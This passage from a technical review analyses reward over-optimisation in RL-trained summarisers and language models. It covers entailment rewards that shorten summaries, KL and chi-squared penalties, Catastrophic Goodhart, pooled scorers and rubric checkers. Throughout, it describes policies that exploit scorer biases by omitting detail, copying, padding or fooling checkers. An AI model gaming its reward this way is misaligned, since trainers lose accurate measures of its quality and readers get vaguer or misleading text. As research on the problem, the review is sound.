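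Compared with the supervised model, the strong-penalty policy raised entailment by 19 points, shortened summaries by 1.6 tokens and lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.5 points. The weak-penalty policy added only 11 more points of entailment, but shortened summaries by another 2.4 tokens and lowered ROUGE-1 by another 3 points. A trainer who relied on ROUGE would probably choose the strong penalty.

The entailment figures aren't independent evidence of quality, because the same classifier supplied the reward. It is an 11-billion-parameter T5 that Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained on Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool existing classifiers. They tested it in *TRUE*, a comparison of automatic factuality checkers. On two sets of XSum summaries with human labels, the classifier scored a consistent summary above an inconsistent one 78% and 84% of the time, where guessing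 would give 50%. It was less reliable when the source was longer than 200 tokens. The researchers also examined 180 texts that at least one of their three best checkers had misjudged, and in 21 the cause was a subtle inconsistency.

As a second check, Roit and colleagues used Q², which generates questions from a summary and compares the summary's answers with the article's. The Q² score rose from 41.1 to 48.4 with the strong penalty and 54.8 with the weak one. This is better evidence, but Q² uses an entailment model to compare the answers, so it might share some of the classifier's faults.

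### What the raters thought

The researchers then had people rate summaries of 100 test articles. Three raters answered four yes-or-no questions about each summary and were told to answer "no" for any slight fault. The questions asked whether the summary was comprehensible, whether the article supported everything in the summary (attribution), whether the summary captured a main idea (salience), and whether it left out inessential details (conciseness). Nearly all the summaries were comprehensible.

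| Summaries | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, before reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Strong penalty | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Weak penalty | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| XSum's own reference summaries | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

The shortest summaries did best on all three questions, and the reference summaries did worst on two. Fewer than a quarter of the reference summaries were fully attributable, so a policy that moves away from them may be improving. ROUGE is a poor guide here because it measures overlap with those references. The step from the strong to the weak penalty lowered ROUGE the most, but it raised attribution by 18 points, compared with 12 in the first step.

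On this evidence, much of the shortening corrected a fault in the supervised model, which had learned from XSum to add details that the article didn't support. The entailment reward taught the model to leave out many of them.

But the questions can't show whether the policy also removed details that readers would have wanted. Raters can penalise extra details under conciseness, but they have no question for penalising missing ones. Salience just requires a main idea to be present, so a summary that states only the main event can get a "yes" on every question. Salience ratings also depend partly on accuracy, because under the guidelines raters must answer "no" if errors in key details obscure the main idea. Some of the gain in salience may therefore come from the same corrections as the gain in attribution.

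Raters accepted far fewer summaries than the classifier did, but training with the weak penalty barely widened the gap. Before training, the classifier accepted 63.9% of summaries and the raters 27.3%, and the gap grew only from 37 to 38 points. The classifier's figure rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29, so almost all of the measured improvement was real. The gap was also about 36 points for the human-written reference summaries, of which the classifier accepted 60% in the training set.

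This is the opposite of over-optimisation. With the strong penalty, the difference was larger, at 44 points, but the comparison is too rough to read much into this, since the classifier judged the whole test set and the raters judged only 100 articles. The paper also calculates the raters' margins of error, about five points either way, as if the three ratings of each summary were independent. The raters all agreed on attribution for 60% of the examples, so the ratings are probably correlated and the true margins wider.

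### How the policy raised its score

To see how the summaries changed during training, Roit and colleagues took 200 validation articles and saved the strong-penalty policy's summary of each one every 4,000 training steps. They picked out 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed from one saved summary to the next, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". Some of these summaries had changed in more than one way.

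| Change | Cases out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Left out a detail such as a place, time or cause | 27 |
| Replaced the main claim | 16 |
| Replaced a detail with a broader description | 13 |
| Replaced one participant or detail with another | 8 |

In one case, the earlier summary stated that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy's death at a water park. The later one mentioned the arrests and the death but not the suspected crime, and it changed the boy's age from three to four. In another case, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. The main event and the people involved usually stayed the same.

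Since the categories overlap, between 27 and 40 of the 60 summaries contained less information after the change. Crowd workers had also made their SNLI hypotheses safe by leaving out information. The sample comes from the strong-penalty policy, which shortened its summaries by only 7%. The researchers didn't repeat the analysis for the weak-penalty policy, where omissions are probably more common.

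Other rewards based on log-probabilities can also remove detail. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to summarise information about users and rewarded it according to the probability of the correct label given the summary. The summaries concentrated on the most decisive facts, mainly users' activities, and neglected subtler information from other sources. Even so, a detail could increase that reward if it helped predict the label. An entailment reward offers no such incentive, so keeping details in the summary depends almost entirely on the KL penalty.

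The policy kept the unsupported details that the classifier didn't detect. By majority vote, raters found 39 of the weak-penalty policy's 100 summaries unattributable. In 28 of them, the fault was a local addition, usually a name, number, place or job title that didn't appear in the article. One summary gave a man's job as ambassador when the article mentioned only his name. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on facts memorised during its training and not on the article alone. More training against the same classifier wouldn't remove such errors, because they don't lower the policy's reward. A different scorer might detect some of them, which is one reason to pool several scorers on this task.

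### Comparison with a preference reward

The researchers also trained the 11-billion-parameter model, with the weak penalty, on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and short summaries. The classifier already classified 94.1% of the supervised model's summaries as entailed. Training with the entailment reward raised this to 99.4% and reduced the average length by 4%, from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens. The reduction was 18% on XSum, where the classifier had rejected more than a third of the supervised model's summaries. The entailment reward seems to shorten text most when there is a lot of unsupported material to remove.

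They compared these summaries with published ones from Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who had trained a summariser on a preference reward. The published summaries averaged 37.1 tokens, 40% longer than the entailment-trained ones, and 94.6% were entailed. The difference in length was smaller when both models summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training, with 32.7 tokens for the preference-trained model and 28.2 for the entailment-trained one.

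These lengths fit the general pattern that preference rewards lengthen text and entailment rewards shorten it. But they don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two policies started from different models and the comparison doesn't include how long the preference-trained model's summaries were before preference training.

Despite their lower entailment score, the preference-trained summaries may well contain more supported information than those of the supervised T5, because they were a third longer and the classifier accepted them about as often. No raters compared the two sets of Reddit summaries, so it is unclear which readers would prefer.

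### The collapse of the small model

The good results on XSum depended on model size. Roit and colleagues trained T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters, all with the strong-penalty settings. The share of entailed summaries rose well above the supervised level at every size. The two larger models changed their average length only slightly, but the smallest ended up writing summaries about half as long as the references, a problem that the entailment score alone would not have revealed.

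The researchers offer two possible explanations. One is that a larger policy generalises better and can earn a high entailment reward while keeping the KL penalty low. The other is that the reference model, which always had the same architecture as the policy, may give uninformative or copied summaries a lower probability when it is larger, so the same β penalises them more.

One way to tell these explanations apart would be to penalise a small policy for diverging from a large reference model. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes a suitable objective. It has the same weights, 1 − α for the reward and α for the penalty, but it measures the policy's divergence from a larger teacher instead of from the policy's own starting point. The teacher was a T5 with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 and 800 million.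 If a small student kept its summaries at a normal length under an entailment reward, its limited capacity couldn't be the whole cause of the collapse.

Another possible cause is that the small model was less accurate before training, when 52.4% of its summaries were entailed, compared with 63.9% of the largest model's. If its details are less reliable, deleting them would raise the reward more. The settings may also have suited it badly, since the researchers chose them in a search on the 11-billion-parameter model. They mention stability problems in training the small one.

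The small model didn't always fail. With α = 0.1 and a temperature of 0.3, its test summaries averaged 17.7 tokens, down from 20.5 before training, and 79.9% were entailed. The paper lists the same length, 17.72 tokens, for the 11-billion-parameter model with the weak penalty, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Raters also judged a small model with the strong penalty and found 38.3% of its summaries attributable, almost the same as the 39.0% for the largest model. Roit and colleagues don't explain how these results fit with the collapse. They may have tested a version saved before it happened.

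These are 2023 results for single-sentence summaries, and even the largest model is small by current standards. If greater capacity prevents collapse, newer models should be less likely to collapse when trained on an entailment reward. But they can still collapse without a KL penalty, as Pham and colleagues' Qwen model did.

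## What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Roit and colleagues tested a few strengths of the KL penalty on one task. More generally, the formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective implies that a strong penalty keeps the policy from drifting far in any direction, but that no penalty strength removes a bias from the reward.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Both parts are averages over the policy's outputs, so they combine into one:

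E_π[ *r*(*y*) − β log( π(*y*) ÷ π_ref(*y*) ) ]

Now take the reference model's probability for each output, multiply it by exp(*r*/β), and divide by a constant *Z* that makes the results sum to one:

π_opt(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · exp( *r*(*y*)/β ) ÷ *Z*

Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting it into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

β log *Z* − β · KL( π ‖ π_opt )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy. The rule for the T5 summarisers, with its exponent of 1/β, is the special case where the reward is the logarithm of the entailment probability.

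Two outputs with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, however else they differ. If one output's reward is higher by Δ, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of exp(Δ/β).

### A length bias under the penalty

Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality *q* plus a bias of *b* for each word, so that *r* = *q* + *bL* for an answer of *L* words. Suppose also that under the reference model length is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and independent of quality. The factor exp(*r*/β) then splits into one part for quality and one for length, and the new length distribution is proportional to

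exp( −(*L* − μ)²/(2σ²) + *bL*/β )

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The bias shifts the mean length from μ to μ + *b*σ²/β words.

Suppose a reference model averages 200 words with a standard deviation of 40, and a scorer deducts 0.005 points per word, as an entailment or precision score might. The average then falls to 120 words at β = 0.1, but only to 184 at β = 0.5. If the reward rises with length (positive *b*), as many preference rewards do, the same formula gives longer answers.

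The stronger penalty also removes most of the improvement in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.2²/β, which is 0.4 points at β = 0.1 and 0.08 at β = 0.5. The drift and the gain both fall by a factor of five.

To see when this becomes harmful, suppose that the lost detail makes outputs 0.1 points worse for readers when the average length is 40 words below 200, and that this harm grows with the square of the shortfall. The last column shows the result if the trainer cancels the bias by adding 0.005 points per word to the reward.

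| β | Average length in words | Gain in quality | Gain minus cost of lost detail | Gain with a correct length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 184 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Without the length term, the best penalty is 0.2, and anything below 0.1 leaves readers worse off than before training. A small constant bias is enough to cause this over-optimisation. The net gain has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* curve, *d*(*a* − *bd*), because the square root of the KL divergence, *d*, is proportional to 1/β in this example. They also found that a penalised run was no better than an unpenalised one at the same KL. The example behaves similarly, since at every β the policy's outputs become 200 words shorter for each point of quality gained.

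With the correct length term, answers average 200 words at any β. The term also removes the half of the KL divergence that comes from shortening the answers. At β = 0.1, this lowers the divergence from 4 nats to 2, and the remaining 2 come from improving the answers. Estimating the right length term is a separate problem, but an imperfect estimate still helps. If the term is 20% too small, 20% of the drift in length remains, which is 16 words at β = 0.1.

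Length and quality usually aren't independent. The better T5 summaries were shorter partly because they left out unsupported details. If quality and length are jointly normal with covariance *c*, the average length changes by (*c* + *b*σ²)/β. The *c*/β part is a side effect of better answers, and a length term that cancels only *b* does not remove it.

A similar estimate works for other features. When the penalty is strong, the change in a feature's average is roughly its covariance with the reward under the reference model, divided by β. A trainer can therefore sample answers before training, score them, and check whether higher scores go with shorter answers, more copying or more refusals. The estimate becomes unreliable as the policy moves further from the reference model. At β = 0.03, for instance, the normal model predicts an average length below zero.

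### Catastrophic Goodhart

In the length example, a stronger penalty at least limits the damage. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some rewards, even a policy extremely close to the reference model can have an enormous score without being any better. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

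They write the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an output and *X* is the scorer's error. The result depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

*e*^(*tx*) · Pr(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞, for every *t* > 0

A reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, for any target *M* and any KL limit ε, however small, some policy has an average reward above *M* and a divergence below ε.

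The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold *t* and raising the probability of scoring above it to *c*/*t*, while otherwise keeping the policy almost identical to the reference model. This adds at least about *c* to the average reward. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly (*c*/*t*) · log( *c*/*t* ÷ original probability ), which shrinks to zero as *t* grows if the reward distribution has a heavy tail.

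For example, suppose the probability of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. Raising the probability of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 points to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of exceeding 100,000 to one in ten thousand also adds at least 10 points, but requires only about 0.002 nats. If the probability of a reward above *t* were *e*^(−*t*) instead, either change would require about 10 nats.

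The result also applies to language models because each new token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over texts therefore corresponds to some policy. If the large rewards come from the scorer's errors and true value is light-tailed, the policies with near-zero KL have almost the same true value as the reference model.

Kwa and colleagues also considered dropping the KL penalty and keeping only outputs that score above a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, heavy-tailed errors caused the same failure as the threshold rose. If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, average true value could rise without limit under either method.

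The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. The paper notes that they are only one family of high-scoring policies and that the outcome depends on the training process. It also tests two preference reward models for heavy tails, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. On random tokens, the smaller model's rewards were light-tailed, while the results for Starling were ambiguous.

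They then searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it couldn't rule out heavy tails, but it found no sign of the exploit in the theorem, where a policy gains a lot of reward with very little divergence.

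If these reward models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the scorer's error depends on the quality of the output. They give an example in which quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But extremely high scores come almost entirely from the noisily scored middle, so demanding ever higher scores stops improving quality. (The paper gives the limiting average as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the best outputs in the noisy group have an advantage that grows with the threshold.)

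### Scores with a ceiling

The theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* doesn't apply to an entailment probability or to factual precision, since neither can exceed 1. The logarithm of an entailment probability has no lower limit, but it can't exceed zero, and a policy gains nothing from a long tail of very low scores. GRPO's rescaling also leaves an upper limit, because dividing by the standard deviation in a group of eight answers can't produce an advantage above about 2.6. Pham and colleagues cite the paper when discussing the limits of KL penalties, but their reward is the share of sentences that are supported, so its failures must have another cause.

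Counts of supported claims and preference rewards are less clear cases. A count is limited only by the maximum output length, and preference scores are often unbounded, so the tails of both distributions are worth checking on samples from the reference model.

A small KL divergence does limit how far the average of any quantity measured from 0 to 1 can move. By Pinsker's inequality, the policy's average can differ from the reference model's by at most the square root of KL/2. At 0.02 nats, the average factuality score, copy share or any other such quantity, tracked or not, can change by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the bound is 1, which rules out no change at all, and the length example reached 4 nats at β = 0.1.

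Between those extremes, a bounded and perfectly accurate score can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. Suppose the reference model gives a full answer 95% of the time, with a factual precision of 0.90, and a one-line answer 5% of the time, with a precision of 1. The optimal policy gives the one-line answer 13% of the time at β = 0.1, 39% at β = 0.04 and 89% at β = 0.02, because the one-line answer scores 0.1 points higher and a weaker penalty increases the effect of that difference.

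This kind of systematic bias is therefore a better explanation than heavy tails for the short, copied and vague answers that factuality scores encourage. It also fits Pham and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty kept copying at its original level but did not stop answers from becoming shorter.

### Chi-squared penalties

Replacing the KL divergence with a penalty that reacts more strongly to unusual outputs does solve the heavy-tail problem in many cases. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

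χ²( π ‖ π_ref ) = E_π[ π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) ] − 1

An output that is 1,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model contributes 1,000 to the chi-squared average but only 6.9 to the KL average. The two policies that exploited the 1/*t*³ tail, with KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.002 nats, have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 10 million. If a reward has a standard deviation of *s* under the reference model, no policy can raise its average by more than *s* times the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

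Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used this property to define a reasonable proxy and limit the harm from optimising it. In their definition, a proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r*, greater than zero, over outputs from the base policy (here, the reference model). Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, they proved that

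true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − *r*²) · χ² ) ]

The square root is the most the policy could have gained from the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Any further gain must come from the correlated part. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, the uncorrelated part can account for at most 0.6 standard deviations of the proxy gain, so a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38.

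This suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − *r*²) and *r* is its correlation with overall quality. A less reliable proxy therefore needs a stronger penalty. With a correlation of 0.36, close to FactCC's rank correlation with human ratings of faithfulness, the best possible guarantee at χ² = 1 is only 0.19 standard deviations. Estimating *r* usually requires human ratings of the reference model's outputs.

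The guarantee is also one-sided. If the bound is above zero, the policy has improved, but Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which a better policy exists and the bound is not above zero for any policy. Following the bound in those cases would avoid harm by leaving the policy unchanged.

The experiments tested the method on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy was a preference reward model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward was one with 8 billion. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty weight for each method.

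| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Using either penalty mattered far more than which one was used. The chi-squared policy scored 0.13 higher than the KL policy, which is less than the variation between KL runs, but its results were steadier and remained good over a wider range of penalty weights. The "true" reward was also a learned model, and the researchers chose not to train on it directly because a policy could hack it too.

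Their largest improvements came from penalising differences in the situations the policy reaches, and not only in the actions it chooses, in environments where actions have lasting effects. In a simulation of insulin treatment, for example, a small change in dosing can gradually lead to very different blood sugar levels. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a model that writes one answer to one prompt, but they could differ for an agent that searches for evidence over several turns. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and penalty.

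In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) modified DPO, which compares the preferred and rejected answers using the logarithm of the probability ratio *z* = π/π_ref. Their method, χPO, replaces log *z* with *z* + log *z*, which amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If the rejected answer's probability stays fixed, the margin DPO reaches by making the preferred answer ten times as likely is reached by χPO when that answer is only 2.4 times as likely.

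The difference is much larger at the extremes. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make an output up to about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference model, compared with at most 11 times with the chi-squared term.

An example from the paper shows why this helps when data are scarce. Suppose the reference model can give four answers, and the reward learned from preference data is wrong about two rare ones because neither appeared in the data. The last two columns are calculated from this set-up with β = 0.1.

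| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Excellent but rare | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Bad and rare | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 1% | 2% |

In this example, the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03 with DPO but rises to 0.36 with χPO. Raising β to 0.5 also prevents the fall with DPO. But Huang and colleagues show that in a more general version of the example, DPO improves far more slowly than χPO as the amount of data grows, even with the best β for each method.

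The main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy. With *n* preference pairs, χPO's shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to √(*C*/*n*), where *C* is the other policy's average probability ratio to the reference model. A policy close to the reference model has a small *C*, so χPO should do nearly as well as any policy whose answers are well represented in the data. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-represented policy the model could learn. However, the constants in χPO's guarantee can be large because they grow exponentially with the range of the reward. The paper is mainly theoretical but includes an experimental comparison on the TL;DR summarisation task.

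The theorem assumes that the preferences come from the true reward, with random disagreement but no systematic bias. If a factuality checker chooses the preferred answers, the "true" reward in the theorem is the checker's score, including any bias toward short or copied text. More data then help χPO learn that bias accurately.

Online training with a chi-squared penalty has the same limitation. As with KL, training multiplies the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards by the same factor, even if one earned its reward by being better and the other by being shorter. In the length example, switching to chi-squared would change how far the policy moves at a given β, but its answers would still get 200 words shorter for every point of quality gained.

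## Pooling several scorers

KL and chi-squared penalties limit how far a policy moves but do not correct biases in the reward, whereas pooling scorers changes the reward itself. If the scorers make different mistakes, a text that one scorer rates too highly will usually get lower scores from the others. A policy trained on their average, or penalised when they disagree, should then gain less from exploiting any single scorer.

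*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested pooling with both preference and entailment rewards. Pooling clearly helped with preference rewards but made little difference with the entailment reward. It didn't stop outputs from drifting longer or shorter.

### How they built the pools

The Google researchers pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 scorers for each size and task. A pretrain ensemble combines five scorers from different pretraining runs, while a finetune ensemble combines five from the same one.

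Of the three tasks, TL;DR (Reddit summaries) and Helpfulness (conversations between people and a digital assistant) used preference rewards. The third, XSum, used entailment classifiers trained on Adversarial NLI as scorers.

The researchers compared four ways of combining scores. Suppose five scorers give a text 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The mean is 0.70, the median 0.80 and the minimum 0.30. The fourth rule directly penalises disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, which gives 0.49.

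Preference scores need an adjustment before they can be combined this way. A preference model learns only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt changes none of its predictions. If each scorer had its own constant, the minimum might pick the scorer with the lowest constant. The researchers added a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Entailment classifiers output probabilities and don't have this problem.

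The researchers evaluated the results with a larger T5 fine-tuned on the same data as the scorers. For the two preference tasks, they also used PaLM 2, which hadn't been trained on that data.

### The gains on preference rewards

On ordinary validation data, scorers of the same size were almost equally accurate. For the 3-billion-parameter scorers on TL;DR, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet they often gave their top scores to different summaries. Given 16 candidates, two scorers from different pretraining runs ranked the same one highest 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two from the same run.

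When a scorer picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.2 points on average. The gain was 89% as large when measured by scorers from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when measured by scorers from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to one pretraining run, and a finetune ensemble, whose members share a pretraining run, would count part of that quarter as real improvement.

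With best-of-64 sampling and the mean as the pooled score, the win rates on TL;DR follow the same order. The larger T5 determines these rates by comparing the chosen summaries with the original model's.

| Scorer | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

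Five 770-million-parameter scorers from different pretraining runs did about as well as one scorer with 3 billion parameters. The rule for combining scores mattered less. For the largest ensemble of separately pretrained scorers, the win rate was 88.3% with the minimum, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation, and 90.0% with the mean. Penalising disagreement was slightly better than using the mean only at the smallest size. In comparisons judged by PaLM 2, the ensembles' choices also beat those of single scorers on both preference tasks.

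Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-*n*, which makes over-optimisation easier to see. The next table shows the larger T5's average score on TL;DR after training against 770-million-parameter scorers, whose scores are again pooled by taking the mean.

| β | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
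| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

Under a strong KL penalty, pooling made no difference because the policy hardly changed. Weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score for single models and finetune ensembles but still raised it for pretrain ensembles. Pooling thus allowed more optimisation before quality fell, but it didn't remove the limit. With the smallest scorers, the same change lowered even the pretrain ensemble's score, from −0.34 to −0.82.

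These figures may also be too favourable. Measured over-optimisation was greater with PaLM 2 as the judge than with the larger T5, probably because the T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the scorers and shared some of their errors.

### Shorter on XSum, longer on TL;DR

On XSum, with the entailment reward, ensembles improved the larger T5's score only slightly, and it hardly mattered whether their members shared a pretraining run. With the pretrain ensemble and with each of its members, the summaries quickly became shorter during training and a smaller share of their words were numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every scorer rewards the same easy strategy of writing short summaries, which leaves little for pooling to correct. The judge was trained on the same entailment data, so it probably favours short summaries too, and even the small gain may not reflect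 better summaries.

On TL;DR, with the preference reward, outputs drifted in the opposite direction. Under the pretrain ensemble, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Training greatly amplified both tendencies from the preference data, where preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more.

The Reddit posts are unlikely to explain the lengthening, because summaries became slightly shorter when Roit and colleagues trained on the same dataset with an entailment reward. Their policy was larger and their KL penalty stronger, which could explain why the change was small but not why it went in the opposite direction.

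Pooling left a formatting bias as well as a length bias. On Helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% under the ensemble, although only 8% of answers in the preference data had that format.

### Why disagreement gives no warning

For a given text, a scorer's output can be split into three parts:

*r*ₘ = *q* + *s* + *e*ₘ

Here *q* is the text's quality, *s* is an error that all the scorers share, and *e*ₘ is scorer *m*'s own error. If the individual errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, averaging *K* scorers reduces the standard deviation of their contribution to σ/√*K* but leaves the shared error unchanged. The disagreement between scorers depends only on their individual errors, so a text with a large shared error can still look safe.

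The same holds for a length bias. Taking the mean of five scorers that deduct between 0.003 and 0.007 points per word, with an average of 0.005, would shorten answers exactly as much as using one scorer that deducts 0.005.

Penalising disagreement between scorers can increase the pressure towards vague summaries. Suppose five entailment classifiers give a detailed summary scores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and give a vague one scores between 0.96 and 0.98. The vague summary's mean is 0.17 higher. Subtracting the standard deviation from each mean increases that lead to 0.23, because the scorers disagree more about the detailed summary.

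Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the scorers' agreement to how ensembles behave on inputs unlike their training data. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two labels but underestimate it for unfamiliar inputs. On TL;DR, every scorer learned from comparisons in which the better summary tended to be a little longer. If that data contained few very long summaries that people disliked, all the scorers could extend the preference for length to very long summaries.

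In these experiments, the scorers' rankings of TL;DR summaries became less similar as training went on, especially under weak KL penalties. This disagreement was useful because it showed that some of what the policy learned exploited individual scorers. It did not reveal the lengthening, which the scorers all rewarded.

The scorers' agreement on XSum may have been correct, since even perfect entailment judges would tend to favour short summaries without numbers. Pooling can reduce scoring errors, but the main problem here is that entailment doesn't measure everything that matters in a summary.

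A more varied pool might reduce learned biases further. Entailment datasets differ in whether short hypotheses tend to be entailed, so classifiers trained on different datasets could partly cancel each other's length biases. But the pool would still reward deleting doubtful claims. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test such a pool, since they trained all their XSum scorers on the same dataset.

### Would a more accurate scorer do better?

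Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that making a scorer more accurate, an alternative to adding more scorers, can produce a worse policy. They trained scorers for relevance, factuality and completeness on a question-answering dataset, varying the number of training steps. The factuality scorers ranged from 64% to 77% accuracy. When they used PPO to train three sizes of T5 against these scorers, moderately accurate scorers produced the best policies for all three rewards.

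The evidence for a paradox is weak. The policies were evaluated with other learned scorers, and the one for factuality was 77.8% accurate, barely better than the best scorer used in training. The result may also be partly due to chance. When many scorers are compared and the results are noisy, the top result is more likely to come from one of the many moderately accurate scorers than from the single most accurate one.

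Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate scorers give more varied rewards, which help the policy explore. That fits their relevance results, but on factuality the scorer that worked best for the smallest T5 gave less varied rewards than the most accurate scorer. They don't report output lengths, so we can't tell from the study whether scorer accuracy affects length drift.

A larger, more recent comparison favours the accurate scorer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. A weak or a strong language model checked whether an answer met each criterion. On medical questions, the weak checker agreed with a panel of three leading models 83% of the time, and the strong one 92%.

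Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the checker's newly accepted criteria the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

But even the policy trained with the strong checker got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover. When the panel compared medical answers without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78% of questions. Factual correctness fell by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale, while answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, which encourages longer answers, as counting supported claims does.

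The weak checker made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. The similarity is a reason to doubt that pooling the two checkers would remove most of the errors, though it doesn't prove that they failed on the same answers.

With an entailment reward, a capable checker can also make answers shrink faster. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) compared four checkers in a medical question-answering system that searches for evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. A penalty for answers under 50 characters raised the average to 216, but the policy then stopped searching for evidence on 98% of questions.

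A small medical classifier avoided this collapse, and the policy trained with it gave answers slightly closer to doctors' reference answers (similarity 0.600 compared with 0.591). However, a checker that labelled over 97% of claims "neutral", and so gave almost no training signal, reached 0.599. Each result comes from one training run, so these scores can't establish which checker is best. Ji and colleagues recommend examining how a checker labels the policy's own outputs during training, because accuracy on a standard test didn't predict either failure.

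### Recent work on pooled judges

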